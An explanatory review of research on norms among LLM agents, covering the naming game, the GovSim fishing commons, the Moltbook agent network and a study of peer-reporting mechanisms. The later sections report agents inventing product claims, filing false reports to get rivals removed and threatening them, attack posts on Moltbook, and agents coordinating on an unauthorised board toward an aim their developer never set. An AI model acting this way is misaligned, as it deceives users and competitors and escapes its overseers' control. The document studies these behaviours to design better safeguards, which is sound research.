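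To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked each one ten times what theory the game resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting the final outcome. The questions were rather leading, since asking how a game will converge implies that it will. A model may also recognise a game when asked but not use that knowledge when it plays.

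Barrie and Törnberg also object that a rule in the program makes agreement almost inevitable. They write that agents discard every other name after a match, so it is trivial that they choose the same one again.

Ashery and colleagues answered both points in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They defend the discarding rule as a standard part of the naming game and argue that it does not explain agreement across a group, because different pairs first agree on different letters, and the population would stay divided if every pair kept to its first success. The later simulations by Flint and colleagues provide a stronger answer, because nearly all populations still converge when there is no discarding rule and an agent's choice depends only on its last five games.

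To test for data leakage, Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A model recalling the literature on naming games should have answered a population, since most of that literature is about populations. In their reply, they also note that no textbook could tell agents which of two equally good letters to choose. Leakage cannot explain why Llama 3.1 populations abandoned one letter unprompted, or why different models favour different words.

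A less convincing argument in the reply is that committed minorities could not have succeeded if agents were following a memorised strategy, because the best strategy once everyone agrees is to keep to the convention. But a memorised strategy can depend on what other agents do. An agent that had learned from a textbook to match its partner's recent choices would also switch once it met enough committed agents.

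The reply shows that the models could not have recalled the outcome, but they may well have learned from text the habit of repeating a success and switching after a failure. This matters little for agreement on a letter, because even the very simple agents in the standard naming game agree without having read anything. The collective bias is harder to explain as recall and is the more important finding.

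The objection is more serious for the donor game. Rewarding generous people and refusing to help stingy ones is a well-known strategy, in research and in ordinary life, so Claude's agents did not need to discover it. However, GPT-4o was presumably trained on much of the same research, and its agents gave less with each generation. Recall may explain where the strategies came from, but not why only some populations adopted generous ones. Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage can spoil other experiments. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models' responses attributed their choices in the ultimatum game to the published literature.

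Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on entirely new games, though they admit such games are hard to invent. They note that people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

### Norms, or products of the prompt and the training data?

Agents can enforce a norm among themselves even if they learned the behaviour from text. Anagnou and Salge focus on whether group members maintain the behaviour through their effects on one another. They apply their three tests (for regularity, social maintenance and more than one possible outcome) to two studies of LLMs.

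In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, models conform to a unanimous but wrong majority, especially when the majority is large or the model is unsure. This conformity is not socially maintained, because the majority is only text and cannot reward or punish the model. Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated regularity and trace it to pretraining on human writing, because later instruction tuning made models less conformist. The same tendency could become part of a real norm if the models joined a group whose members could reward agreement or punish dissent.

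The other study is the naming game, whose outcome they judge to be a norm. Agents converge on one letter, they can raise or lower one another's scores by matching or not, and different runs end on different letters. The outcome meets this last condition only weakly because of the collective bias. It fails the condition in large populations, where every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. The same agents under the same rules can therefore have a norm in a group of 24 but not in a group of 10,000.

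Anagnou and Salge's conclusion about social maintenance is also less secure than it sounds. They infer it from the game's rules, since Ashery and colleagues did not run the game without payoffs. An agent that sees five games in which everyone chose M might choose M again even with no points at stake, because language models tend to continue patterns and follow majorities.

Anagnou and Salge discuss the donor game without testing it. It seems to pass the test of several outcomes, since some populations of Claude agents became generous and similar ones did not. Showing donors less of the recipient's record comes close to a test of social maintenance, because it makes giving and refusing less effective as reward and punishment. Giving rose less as a result, as it should if agents were maintaining it. But if Claude agents became generous mainly by rewriting their strategies, much of the increase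 would not count as socially maintained.

In both games, the agents' motive comes from the prompt, which instructs them to maximise their points or units. Anagnou and Salge therefore think these experiments show that LLMs can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form without a score to maximise. For instance, an agent that buys supplies for a company may have instructions to get a good deal while also trying to be helpful to the seller's agent. Its training would largely determine which it prioritises.

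Anagnou and Salge propose comparing games that have explicit payoffs with games that let the agent decide what matters, and comparing models before and after instruction training. The naming-game preprint includes a small comparison of the second kind. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training had almost no initial preference between two random strings, choosing one 50.6 per cent of the time, but its preference rose to 63 per cent after one game. Instruction training therefore cannot be the only source of collective bias. For agents already in use, Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying a system's logs with communication between agents removed, to see whether a shared behaviour persists.

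## Fishing from a shared lake: norms among LLM agents

An agent in the donor game could refuse to help a miser without hurting anyone else, but people who fish from the same lake damage the stock for everybody if they respond to one person's overfishing by catching more themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities of herders and farmers that had looked after shared pastures and irrigation systems for centuries, largely without government control or private ownership. Many scholars had thought that common-pool resources like these, or a shared lake, would collapse without one or the other.

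Ostrom drew several design principles from such cases. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, name three of them as the basis for a simulated fishing village:

- Members monitor how much the others take.
- Sanctions are graduated, starting small and growing with repeated or serious offences.
- The people who have to follow the rules help to make them.

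### One month on the lake

The best-known lake for language models is older. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of one model fish from a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches and announces who took what.
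3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months.

With a stock of *h* tons, the largest sustainable catch is the largest *x* for which

2 × (*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*,

which is half the stock. From a full lake the group can take 50 tons, or 10 each. The 50 tons left behind then double to 100.

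If one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons double to 80. To refill the lake by the following month, the group must again leave 50 tons, so it can catch 30 instead of 50. If the agents share that loss equally, each loses 4 tons. The overfisher is still 6 tons ahead, while the group is 10 tons worse off. If all five take 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month.

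Agents in GovSim cannot fine or exclude anyone. The only sanction they have is what they say to one another.

### The 2024 scores

Piatti and colleagues also described the same mathematics as a shared pasture and as a river that factories pollute. They ran each version five times per model. These are the averages over all three for the models that ever lasted 12 months:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average catch per agent (sustainable maximum 120) |
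|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, never lasted 12 months and usually exhausted the resource in the first month or two.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to poor foresight. When they asked models individually how much to take, none gave a sustainable answer more than 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this question accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so the correlation doesn't prove that poor planning caused the overfishing. But it does suggest that many agents overfished because they miscalculated, which they could do without being selfish.

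The scenario used to present the game also mattered. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing game and added a version about housemates who have to clear away rubbish before it makes their house unlivable. They describe the two games as mathematically equivalent. Three of eleven models lasted the full 12 months in every run of the fishing game, and eight of the eleven did so in the rubbish version.

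Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models were more careful about avoiding a loss than about making a gain. The agents may also have been acting in role, since an agent that does what a fisher is expected to do will empty the lake, while one that acts like a good housemate will keep the house tidy. Agents in the house also proposed taking turns, which agents on the lake never did. The domestic story seems to have prompted them to use a norm that people apply to chores.

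### What talking does

Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of discussion by having the four best models play without it, and overuse of the resource rose by 22 per cent. When agents could talk, they mostly negotiated limits (54 per cent of remarks) or shared information (45 per cent). Only about 1 per cent were excuses or attempts to punish someone. These shares are approximate because GPT-4 Turbo sorted the remarks into categories, and it agreed with a human annotator on the finer subcategories 72 per cent of the time.

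Discussion in GovSim starts after the first harvest, so it can't prevent overfishing in the first month. Curvo and colleagues showed how much this matters by mixing two models. Groups made up only of GPT-4o mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, while groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents fished almost perfectly. Four DeepSeek agents with one GPT-4o mini agent lasted 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o mini agents, one run in three lasted, and with three or four the lake collapsed almost at once. If three agents take 20 tons each and the other two take 10 each, only 20 of the lake's 100 tons remain when the discussion begins.

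Talking changed the agents' behaviour when enough fish survived the first month. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent pointed out that a GPT-4o mini agent called Luke had taken 20 tons, and proposed a limit of 10 each. Luke agreed to keep to it "if everyone else does the same", as a conditional cooperator would. But cooperative partners did not always keep a group going. A group of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

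An agent that wants to overfish is harder to persuade than one that has miscalculated. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer that had not seen their history and had instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the others objected. (*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* adapts this lake to groups with bad actors, whom the other agents can report.)

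### "What if everybody did that?"

Universalization means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. Taken literally, this test would make it wrong to become a dentist, because a society of only dentists would collapse. Levine and colleagues (2020) point out this problem in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* and propose that people instead ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Most people don't want to be dentists, so everyone can feel free to become one without causing harm.

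Their experiments concerned a new kind of fishing hook, which is harmless if a few people on a lake use it and ruinous if many do. Suppose *n* people would like to use the hook. On this theory, using it seems wrong when

U(*n*) < U(0),

that is, when the outcome if all *n* use it is worse than the outcome if nobody does. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, the judgments of both adults and children were consistent with the theory.

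Piatti and colleagues gave their agents something simpler. They added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. The program filled in the sustainable amount. Excluding two cases that already lasted the full 12 months, this one sentence added four months to the average survival time. Curvo and colleagues repeated the test on the lake, mostly with three runs per model:

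| Model | Months without the sentence | Months with it | Catch per agent without it | Catch per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.3 | 115.9 |

The last row, for GPT-4o, is the most informative. Its agents avoided depleting the lake even without the sentence, but they caught only about 6 tons a month each, compared with nearly 10 with it. An appeal to conscience is unlikely to make cautious agents catch more fish, so much of the effect probably came from the number in the sentence. Agents could use it as a limit to fish up to, whether they had been catching too much or too little.

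The sentence works as a frame because agents could have calculated everything in it from the rules. It also supplies the content of a norm, a limit that applies to everyone. Agents read it before the first harvest, when they cannot yet talk to each other, but it gives them no way to deal with anyone who ignores the limit. Testing a version that states the number without mentioning "everyone" would help show whether the moral idea has any effect beyond that of the arithmetic.

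*Kant-Q* (2026) takes the moral idea more literally and builds it into the training of reinforcement-learning agents. The algorithm learns a single action for all the agents, so no agent can plan to act differently from the rest. On GovSim's lake, each agent caught the full 120 tons. Agents that learned separately, with the group's total catch as their reward, also sustained the fish population and averaged 113 tons, but some took much more than others. Universalization both limits the total catch and divides it fairly here because the five agents are identical. If one of them needed more fish than the others, it would be less clear what "everybody doing the same" meant.

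An equal catch of 10 tons is also weak evidence of a social norm. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents each take 10 tons in the first month, before anyone has proposed that amount, because each works out an equal share of what the lake can regrow. Agents that make the same calculation can behave the same way without any pressure from one another.

### How newer models manage

GovSim's original scores are out of date. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight more recent models on a version of the lake where each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round to survive. Any shortfall comes out of the agent's savings, and an agent that cannot cover it drops out for good. In half of the runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and adopt them by majority vote. The table gives the number of runs, out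 of five, in which the lake lasted 12 rounds and no agent dropped out.

| Model | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 |

Small models have clearly improved. GPT-5.4 Nano usually kept the whole group alive, while GPT-4o mini had not got past the first month. But Claude Haiku 4.5, also a recent model, emptied the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. Without laws, Mistral Large 3's lake always lasted, but most of its agents caught too little and starved. Rehm tested mostly the smaller models in each family, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

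GPT-5.4 Mini got a perfect score, but its agents could have caught more fish. They caught exactly 70 per cent of the sustainable yield with no inequality, which is what happens if each takes 7 tons every round. They seem to have treated the survival minimum as the right amount, although each could have sustainably taken 10 tons. As with the universalization sentence, a number in the prompt may have determined how much they caught.

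Letting agents make laws raised the share of fully successful runs from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This result is only suggestive, because it is not significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. The arrangement follows Ostrom's principle that those bound by a rule should help make it. However, the program enforces the laws and by default takes back any catch above a legal limit, so the arrangement is closer to government than to informal enforcement.

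Laws brought no significant benefit when the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents. Many proposals to remove members failed at the vote. In a controlled test, agents approved the same removal law 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time with an added sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time with one about self-interest.

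The models also seem to favor something like graduated sanctions, at least when a prompt mentions them. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points with a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points with a note that the removed agent would not survive.

### When nobody knows what the lake can bear

GovSim's agents know how fast the fish reproduce. Real fishers often do not, and Gupta and colleagues thought that models might recognise a game with known payoffs from their training data. They therefore hid the formulas. The stock after a harvest, *R*, grows to

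*R* + *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*),

where *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. The researchers list a *K* of 300 fish and 10 villagers, so a rich lake (*r* = 0.6) can yield at most 45 fish a round, or 4.5 each. A scarce one (*r* = 0.2) yields 15, or 1.5 each.

In each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish and may punish one other villager. It sees how hard the others fished and how well they have done, so it can imitate the successful ones. It then revises its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the village. The agents vote, and the winning policy goes into everyone's prompt. A run lasts up to 50 rounds but ends early if the fish stock runs out or any villager starves.

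The experiment crossed the two lakes with two kinds of starting belief. Altruistic agents began with a maxim such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with a maxim such as "Take as much as you can before others do". (There were also mixed groups.) Seven models took part, with ten runs per condition:

| | Altruistic start | Selfish start |
|---|---|---|
| **Scarce lake** | Larger models lasted longer; smaller ones collapsed early | Larger models lasted less long; smaller ones collapsed early |
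| **Rich lake** | Agents of smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved | Smaller models often lasted longer |

Altruism helped only where fish were scarce and the model could adapt. On the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, and the mix of starting beliefs accounted for 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting beliefs.

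The villages' policies suggest one reason. In the published examples, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending maximum effort, wrongly assuming the lake could sustain it. DeepSeek-R1 had cut its target to 0.6 by round 10 and later raised it slightly. GPT-4o cut its target to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only in round 30. In these examples GPT-4o seems to learn slowly, although Gupta and colleagues describe its targets as essentially unchanged. By the time it found a workable limit, many of its villages must have been close to collapse.

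DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its success seems at odds with the free-riding of reasoning models in the public goods game with sanctions. A difference between the games might explain this. An agent that leaves fish in the lake can catch some of their offspring later, so even a selfish agent that calculates carefully has some reason to hold back. That reason disappears in a game played only once. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a Cooperative AI Foundation page, reports that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

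Reasoning also helped on Rehm's shrinking lake, raising the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. However, the agents had reduced the size of the group in all eleven successful runs. A starting reserve of 100 units produced the same success rate, but all five agents survived in ten of its eleven successful runs.

### A shared rule, talk or the threat of punishment

Gupta and colleagues removed parts of their village in turn to see what kept it going, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B:

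| What agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither a vote nor sight of others' results | 16.2 |
| Sight of others' results only | 17.6 |
| A vote on a shared rule only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure is calculated from the overall average of 21.0, assuming equal numbers of runs for each version, as the sample sizes imply. Voting on a rule clearly helped more than seeing others' results, which may even have done harm, because the villager who is ahead today may be the one overfishing. But the benefit of voting depended on the quality of the proposals. With voting alone, GPT-4o's villages lasted 16.7 rounds on average, and those of the other two models lasted 32.3.

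These villagers never talked to each other, so agents can benefit from a shared rule without discussion. In GovSim, the universalization sentence helped several models that discussion could not help, and the discussions were largely about limits. It seems likely that discussion helps mainly by producing a rule that everyone knows, and that it can also correct a careless agent.

The evidence on punishment is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues removed it only in a simulation with simple rule-based agents, where the stock then collapsed faster. Their language-model agents could punish in every version, including the least successful one, so the option to punish was not enough to ensure success. The published settings also list no penalty for the agent that punishes. That removes second-order free-riding, which made punishment fail in Axelrod's norms game. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching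 AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) points out that who bears the burden of punishment among AI agents depends on how people design them.

The penalty was also not graduated. The settings list a fixed loss of 10 fish, which is more than two rounds' sustainable catch on the rich lake and nearly seven rounds' on the scarce one. A villager with few savings could starve after a single punishment, and one death ended the run. Under Ostrom's principle, the first penalty would be milder. A proper test would compare small, growing penalties with large fixed ones and with no penalty, in groups that include agents with a reason to cheat. Most groups in these experiments consisted of identical agents with similar instructions, so few agents opposed a good rule.

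Without much enforcement, a rule depends on the agents' own judgment of what is right, which can be unstable. According to the Centre for Human Progress, *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) found that four frontier models changed between 0 and 22 per cent of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order. The models were judging moral questions, not making decisions in a fishing village, but order could also affect agents that vote on a list of proposals.

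In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model by having it compete in arguments that it also judged. Its judgments then changed less when they reordered the material, but they conclude that a model can become more consistent in this way without getting better at moral judgment. In a village vote, showing each agent the proposals in a different random order would keep any one order from swaying all the agents the same way, but it would not reduce the much larger swings that Rehm produced by changing a sentence.

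## Agents that police one another: Moltbook and a tested reporting system

Agents on an open platform, unlike those on the simulated lakes, belong to different people and pursue different goals. The best-studied example is Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents can post, comment and vote there, while people set them up and watch. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook grew from 149 agents on 30 January to more than 27,000 by 5 February.

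### Warnings and complaints on Moltbook

Early evidence suggested that the agents were enforcing norms. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They classed 18.4 per cent of posts as giving instructions, based on a search for terms such as "run", "must" and "how to". These posts drew a higher share of cautionary replies than other posts, and a slightly lower share of endorsements. Hostile replies were rare.

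This is weak evidence of enforcement, because any post that contains "use" or "should" counts as giving instructions, even if the advice is harmless. A reply counts as enforcement if it contains a word such as "unsafe" or "risky", so an agent that agreed with a post about a security risk could be counted as rebuking its author. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether any agent changed its behaviour after a warning.

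*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer objections. On 9 February, 96 per cent of new posts on Moltbook were automated commands for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. In communities with no connection to cryptocurrency, agents wrote 886 posts about this activity, 305 of which were complaints. One agent protested that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also came from 30 communities that the spam had not reached.

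### Whether anyone takes notice

A complaint enforces a norm only if it reaches the offender or prompts somebody else to act. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. In 91.4 per cent of threads with comments, the original poster never commented. Agents gave no upvotes to 97.3 per cent of comments and hardly ever downvoted.

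Most authors probably did not read the replies to their posts, although an author could read replies without answering them. Agents on Moltbook regularly fetch a checklist from the platform and work through it, and until about 1 March it had no step for looking at replies to their own posts.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether feedback changed what agents wrote. The researchers split each agent's posts into consecutive batches, such as ten at a time, and checked whether each batch moved towards the best-scoring posts of the previous batch and away from the worst-scoring ones. The batches showed no more of this movement than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect on later writing either.

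Their method compares overall topics and wording, so it could miss an agent that stopped giving one piece of dangerous advice. Agents also had little feedback to learn from, since more than half of all posts got no upvotes. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most popular post. That is compatible with these results, because an agent can post more without changing its topics or wording.

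Votes did not reliably punish bad conduct. Zhang and colleagues found that posts meant to manipulate or attack other agents had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. A typical attack post may have gained little, however, because the four highest-scoring ones had about 2.8 million points between them. That is more than half of the total score for attack posts, even if all 15,915 detected attacks were separate posts. Only 7.5 per cent of the responses to attack posts were classified as defensive, and in 17 per cent, agents treated the post as an interesting philosophical question.

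Changes to the platform's own rules had larger effects. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a cap on new agents' activity reduced it by 88 per cent on their first day. After the platform told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotions in its main community, the number of such posts there fell by 83 per cent. Other posting fell too, so cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts only dropped from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. It later rose to 53.1 per cent after the platform changed other rules.

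Moltbook's agents objected to bad behaviour, but there is little sign that their objections worked as sanctions. LLM agents do not always ignore one another, however. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board worked together towards a shared aim that their developer had not set.

### Reports that can remove a rival

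Peer enforcement should have more effect if a complaint can cost the offender something. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, published in July 2026, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, gave agents a way to report one another to the platform, which could then remove the agent they reported. They tested this in three simulated environments:

- In the social media environment, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. In each round, 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post, and each vote earns its author a point. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
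- In the chatbot environment, the program pairs agents at random and gives both the same request from a user. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner gets a point. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishing environment, adapted from GovSim, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. The stock can regrow by at most 225 fish a round, while each agent can catch up to 100. The norms call for sustainable fishing and honesty about catches.

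Each run lasts up to 15 rounds. In each round, an agent can report any number of others, giving a reason for each report. A removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

Half of the agents in each run are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made one kind of bad agent by fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-Next on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples was related to the three environments or to reporting. The good agents in these runs were fine-tuned the same amount on good advice and secure code, so fine-tuning alone could not explain a difference between the good and bad agents.

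The other bad agents got their instructions from a prompt. One version told them to win at all costs and didn't mention enforcement. Another hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and a third directly told them to file reports for that purpose.

### False reports

In the first experiments, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, for example by inventing product features or endorsements from users. In the social media and chatbot environments, the bad agents also filed many false reports against competitors. As a result, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

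The agents sometimes explained why they did this. One bad agent planned to report another because the other agent's product looked like a direct competitor, adding that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also sent private messages threatening rivals or asking other agents to report somebody. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, its fine-tuned bad agents also filed mostly false reports in these two environments.

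This is nearly the opposite of the problem in Axelrod's norms game, where agents lost points by punishing, so punishment died out. Here agents lose nothing by filing a report and can eliminate a competitor with it, so they have a reason to punish too much, and to punish the innocent. The result resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found among people, although these agents were motivated by competition and people seemed to want revenge.

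The number of false reports is probably an overestimate. The researchers counted a report as false if GPT-5 mini, which judged the agents' conduct, had found no violation by the target. But when they checked GPT-5 mini against a more capable model, it had missed 20 to 24 per cent of the agents that the other model considered violators, so some of the reports counted as false must have been accurate. The comparison between good and bad agents is more reliable, since GPT-5 mini judged both.

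The wording of the chatbot prompt may also have encouraged abuse. Agents in that environment rarely reported anyone in early trials, so the researchers added a reminder telling agents to think about how to improve their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had done something they should report. Mentioning the two together might suggest to an agent that reporting could help it win. However, good agents saw the same reminder, and the social media prompt had no equivalent, so the wording cannot explain the whole pattern.

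### Why fishing was different

In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this was strategic. A fisher gains most from removing whoever is emptying the lake, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the worst offenders. An advertiser, by contrast, gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Restrained fishers take fish too, so a selfish agent would still benefit from removing them, though not as much. The agents prompted to win at all costs acted on this incentive. They filed false reports in the fishing environment far more often than the fine-tuned agents did, and within three rounds the platform had removed most of the agents.

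Visibility may partly explain the difference. Every agent on the lake could see what the others had caught, so overfishing was easy to spot, whereas a reader cannot easily tell whether an advertisement is deceptive. An agent with no particular strategy might therefore file more accurate reports about fishing than about advertising. An experiment could test this by hiding individual catches and checking whether false reports increase.

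Another result casts some doubt on how strategic the agents were. Removing one competitor out of 15 should help an agent more than removing one out of 63, but the rate of false reports hardly changed with the number of agents. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that abuse may benefit an agent at any level of competition, or that the models were not sophisticated enough to adjust.

### Five ways to handle a report

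The researchers compared the original system with four alternatives. In all of them, agents file the reports and the platform does the removing:

1. Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
2. Checked asks a small language model, the verifier, to look at the target's recent actions and the reporter's reason. It removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round.
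3. Backfire works like Checked, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This stops repeated abuse, but treats one honest mistake in the same way.
4. RepVote gives each agent a reputation between 0 and 1, based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total for the target, and the verifier looks at the case only when that total reaches 2/3. The total then goes back to zero.
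5. EscRepVote works like RepVote, but false reports do more damage to a reputation, and each one does more damage than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

An agent's reputation is the share of its reports that were valid, calculated as if it had started with two valid reports and one false one. A new agent therefore has a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for a single report to trigger a check.

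EscRepVote replaces *f* with a penalty that grows faster:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The penalty factor *k* is normally 3, so the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

Suppose an agent has filed 10 valid reports and 20 false ones. RepVote gives it a reputation of 12/33, or 0.36. Two of its reports against the same target would add up to 0.73, enough to trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, the penalty is three times the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20, or 630, and the reputation is 12/643, or about 0.02. At that level, it would take 36 reports to trigger a check.

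| Agent's record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 valid | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 valid, 1 false | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 valid, 5 false | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 10 valid, 20 false | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The faster-growing penalty defends against what Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering, in which an agent files some accurate reports to cover for false ones. Under RepVote, an agent can keep its reputation at 2/3 or more by filing two valid reports for every false one, so an agent that files 300 reports could include 100 false ones.

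Making each false report count three times would reduce this to 42, but an agent with a fixed mix of valid and false reports would still settle at a steady reputation, about 0.25 if half its reports were false. Under EscRepVote, its reputation would not settle. To keep a reputation of 2/3, an agent needs 3 × *f* × (*f* + 1) valid reports for *f* false ones, which is 6 for one false report, 18 for two and 1,260 for twenty. Out of 300 reports, at most 9 could be false.

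### Which mechanism worked best

To compare the mechanisms, the researchers recorded the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism had removed by the end of every round. An agent counted as a violator if GPT-5 mini found at least one clear violation during the run. Plotting the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed gives a curve. The score is the area under this curve divided by the area for a mechanism that removes agents at random, so a random mechanism scores 1. If the curve is a straight line, a score of 3 means the mechanism removed violators at three times the rate of compliant agents.

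The table gives the average score over eight repeats, with the best in each row in bold.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media | Hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
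| Social media | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
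| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing | Hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in more settings than any other mechanism. It did particularly well when prompts encouraged agents to abuse reporting, because agents were removed when the verifier rejected their false reports. But in the chatbot environment with fine-tuned agents, it scored 0.72, which was the worst result in the table and worse than removing agents at random.

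 Backfire's five first places include all three settings in which the prompt told agents outright to abuse reports.

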